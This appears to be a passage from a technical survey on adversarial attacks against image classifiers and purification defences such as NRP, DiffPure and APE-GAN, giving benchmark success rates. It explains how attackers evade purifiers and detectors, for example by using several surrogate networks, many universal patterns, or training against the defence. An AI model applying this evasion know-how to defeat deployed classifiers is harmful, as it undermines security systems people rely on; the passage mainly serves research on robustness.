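The classifier receives $G(z)$ instead of $x$. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* (2018) explains that legitimate images should lie closer than adversarial ones to what the generator can produce. If the generator can draw only plausible digits, its best match for a noisy 3 should be a clean 3. But the match also loses any real detail that the generator cannot draw. Samangouei and colleagues warn that a poorly trained GAN hurts accuracy on both clean and attacked images, and that the search settings are hard to tune without knowing the attack.

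NRP, one of the defences in the 2026 benchmark, learns to clean images by self-supervision, without labels. Its training first makes noise that pushes a fixed network's internal features as far as possible from their clean values. The purifier then learns to output an image whose features match the clean ones. The training noise closely resembles the noise that feature separation produces, yet in the benchmark feature separation still succeeded on about 70% of images after NRP had cleaned them.

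DiffPure cleans an image by adding random noise to it and then running a diffusion model's denoising steps. If the adversarial noise has an RMS size of 16 levels and the random noise 64, the random noise largely hides the adversarial pattern. It also hides similarly faint real details, which the diffusion model then has to generate anew. Adding more noise removes more of the attack but makes the restored image more likely to show something else.

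Wang and colleagues found that attackers can get past the purifier NRP more easily by making noise against several networks, even without knowing about the purifier. After NRP, an iterated attack with momentum succeeded on 58.5% of images when it used only ResNet-50 and on 93.8% when it used four networks. After DiffPure, the figures were 13.3% and 20.6%. Targeted noise was much more fragile against both purifiers. L2T, the strongest targeted attack in the benchmark, made the classifier choose the target class on only 2.7% of images after NRP and 2.9% after DiffPure. A third purifier, HGD, barely weakened L2T, which still succeeded on 86.8% of images.

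An attacker who knows about a purifier can treat it and the classifier as one frozen network and train the generator against both, so that the loss rewards only noise that survives cleaning. A purifier that adds random noise makes this harder, because the attacker has to find a pattern that works on average over many random draws. A purifier that runs a search or many denoising steps makes the gradient slow to compute or only approximate. These obstacles hinder the attack but do not rule it out. *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) reports that Carlini and Wagner broke APE-GAN and the similar defence MagNet, both of which let gradients pass through the cleaning step.

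Wang and colleagues' main comparison used noise from undefended surrogate models. The scores for the purifiers NRP and DiffPure therefore measure accuracy against an attacker who has not adapted to the defence, not worst-case accuracy.

### Looking for a repeated pattern

A universal perturbation has a weakness that per-image noise lacks, because the same pattern appears in every attacked image. If a pixel's value varies between photographs with a standard deviation of 60 levels and the pattern shifts it by 10, the shift is invisible in one image. Averaging 400 attacked images reduces the standard deviation to 60/√400 = 3 levels, so a defender who knows the pixel's usual average can see the shift.

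A defender who has an estimate of the pattern can check a new image even more easily, by multiplying each pixel value by the sign of the pattern at that position and adding up the results. For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a pattern of ±10, the pattern contributes about 1.5 million to the total. If pixel values varied independently, the photograph would typically contribute about 23,000. Neighbouring pixels in real photographs are alike, so the gap between the two contributions would be smaller, especially for smooth patterns.

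An attacker who expects this check can use many patterns, which generators such as NAG's produce easily. If the attacker uses 100 unrelated patterns equally often, each appears in only one attacked image in 100, so the average contains a hundredth of each pattern. Together they shift a typical pixel by about 1 level instead of 10, and the defender would need about 40,000 images instead of 400 to see the shift as clearly. The attacker can also switch to noise made for each photograph. The defender may still find a shared pattern, since Poursaeed and colleagues saw common patterns in GAP's image-dependent noise.

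A defender can instead train a second network to tell attacked images from clean ones, without looking for any particular pattern. An attacker who knows about this detector can include it in the generator's training, so that the noise has to fool both the classifier and the detector. AdvGAN's discriminator already has a similar role, because it rewards the generator for images that pass as real. *APE-GAN* argues for removing the noise instead, partly because Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods. They also bypassed APE-GAN itself, which shows that removal has the same weakness when the attacker can include the defence in the optimisation.
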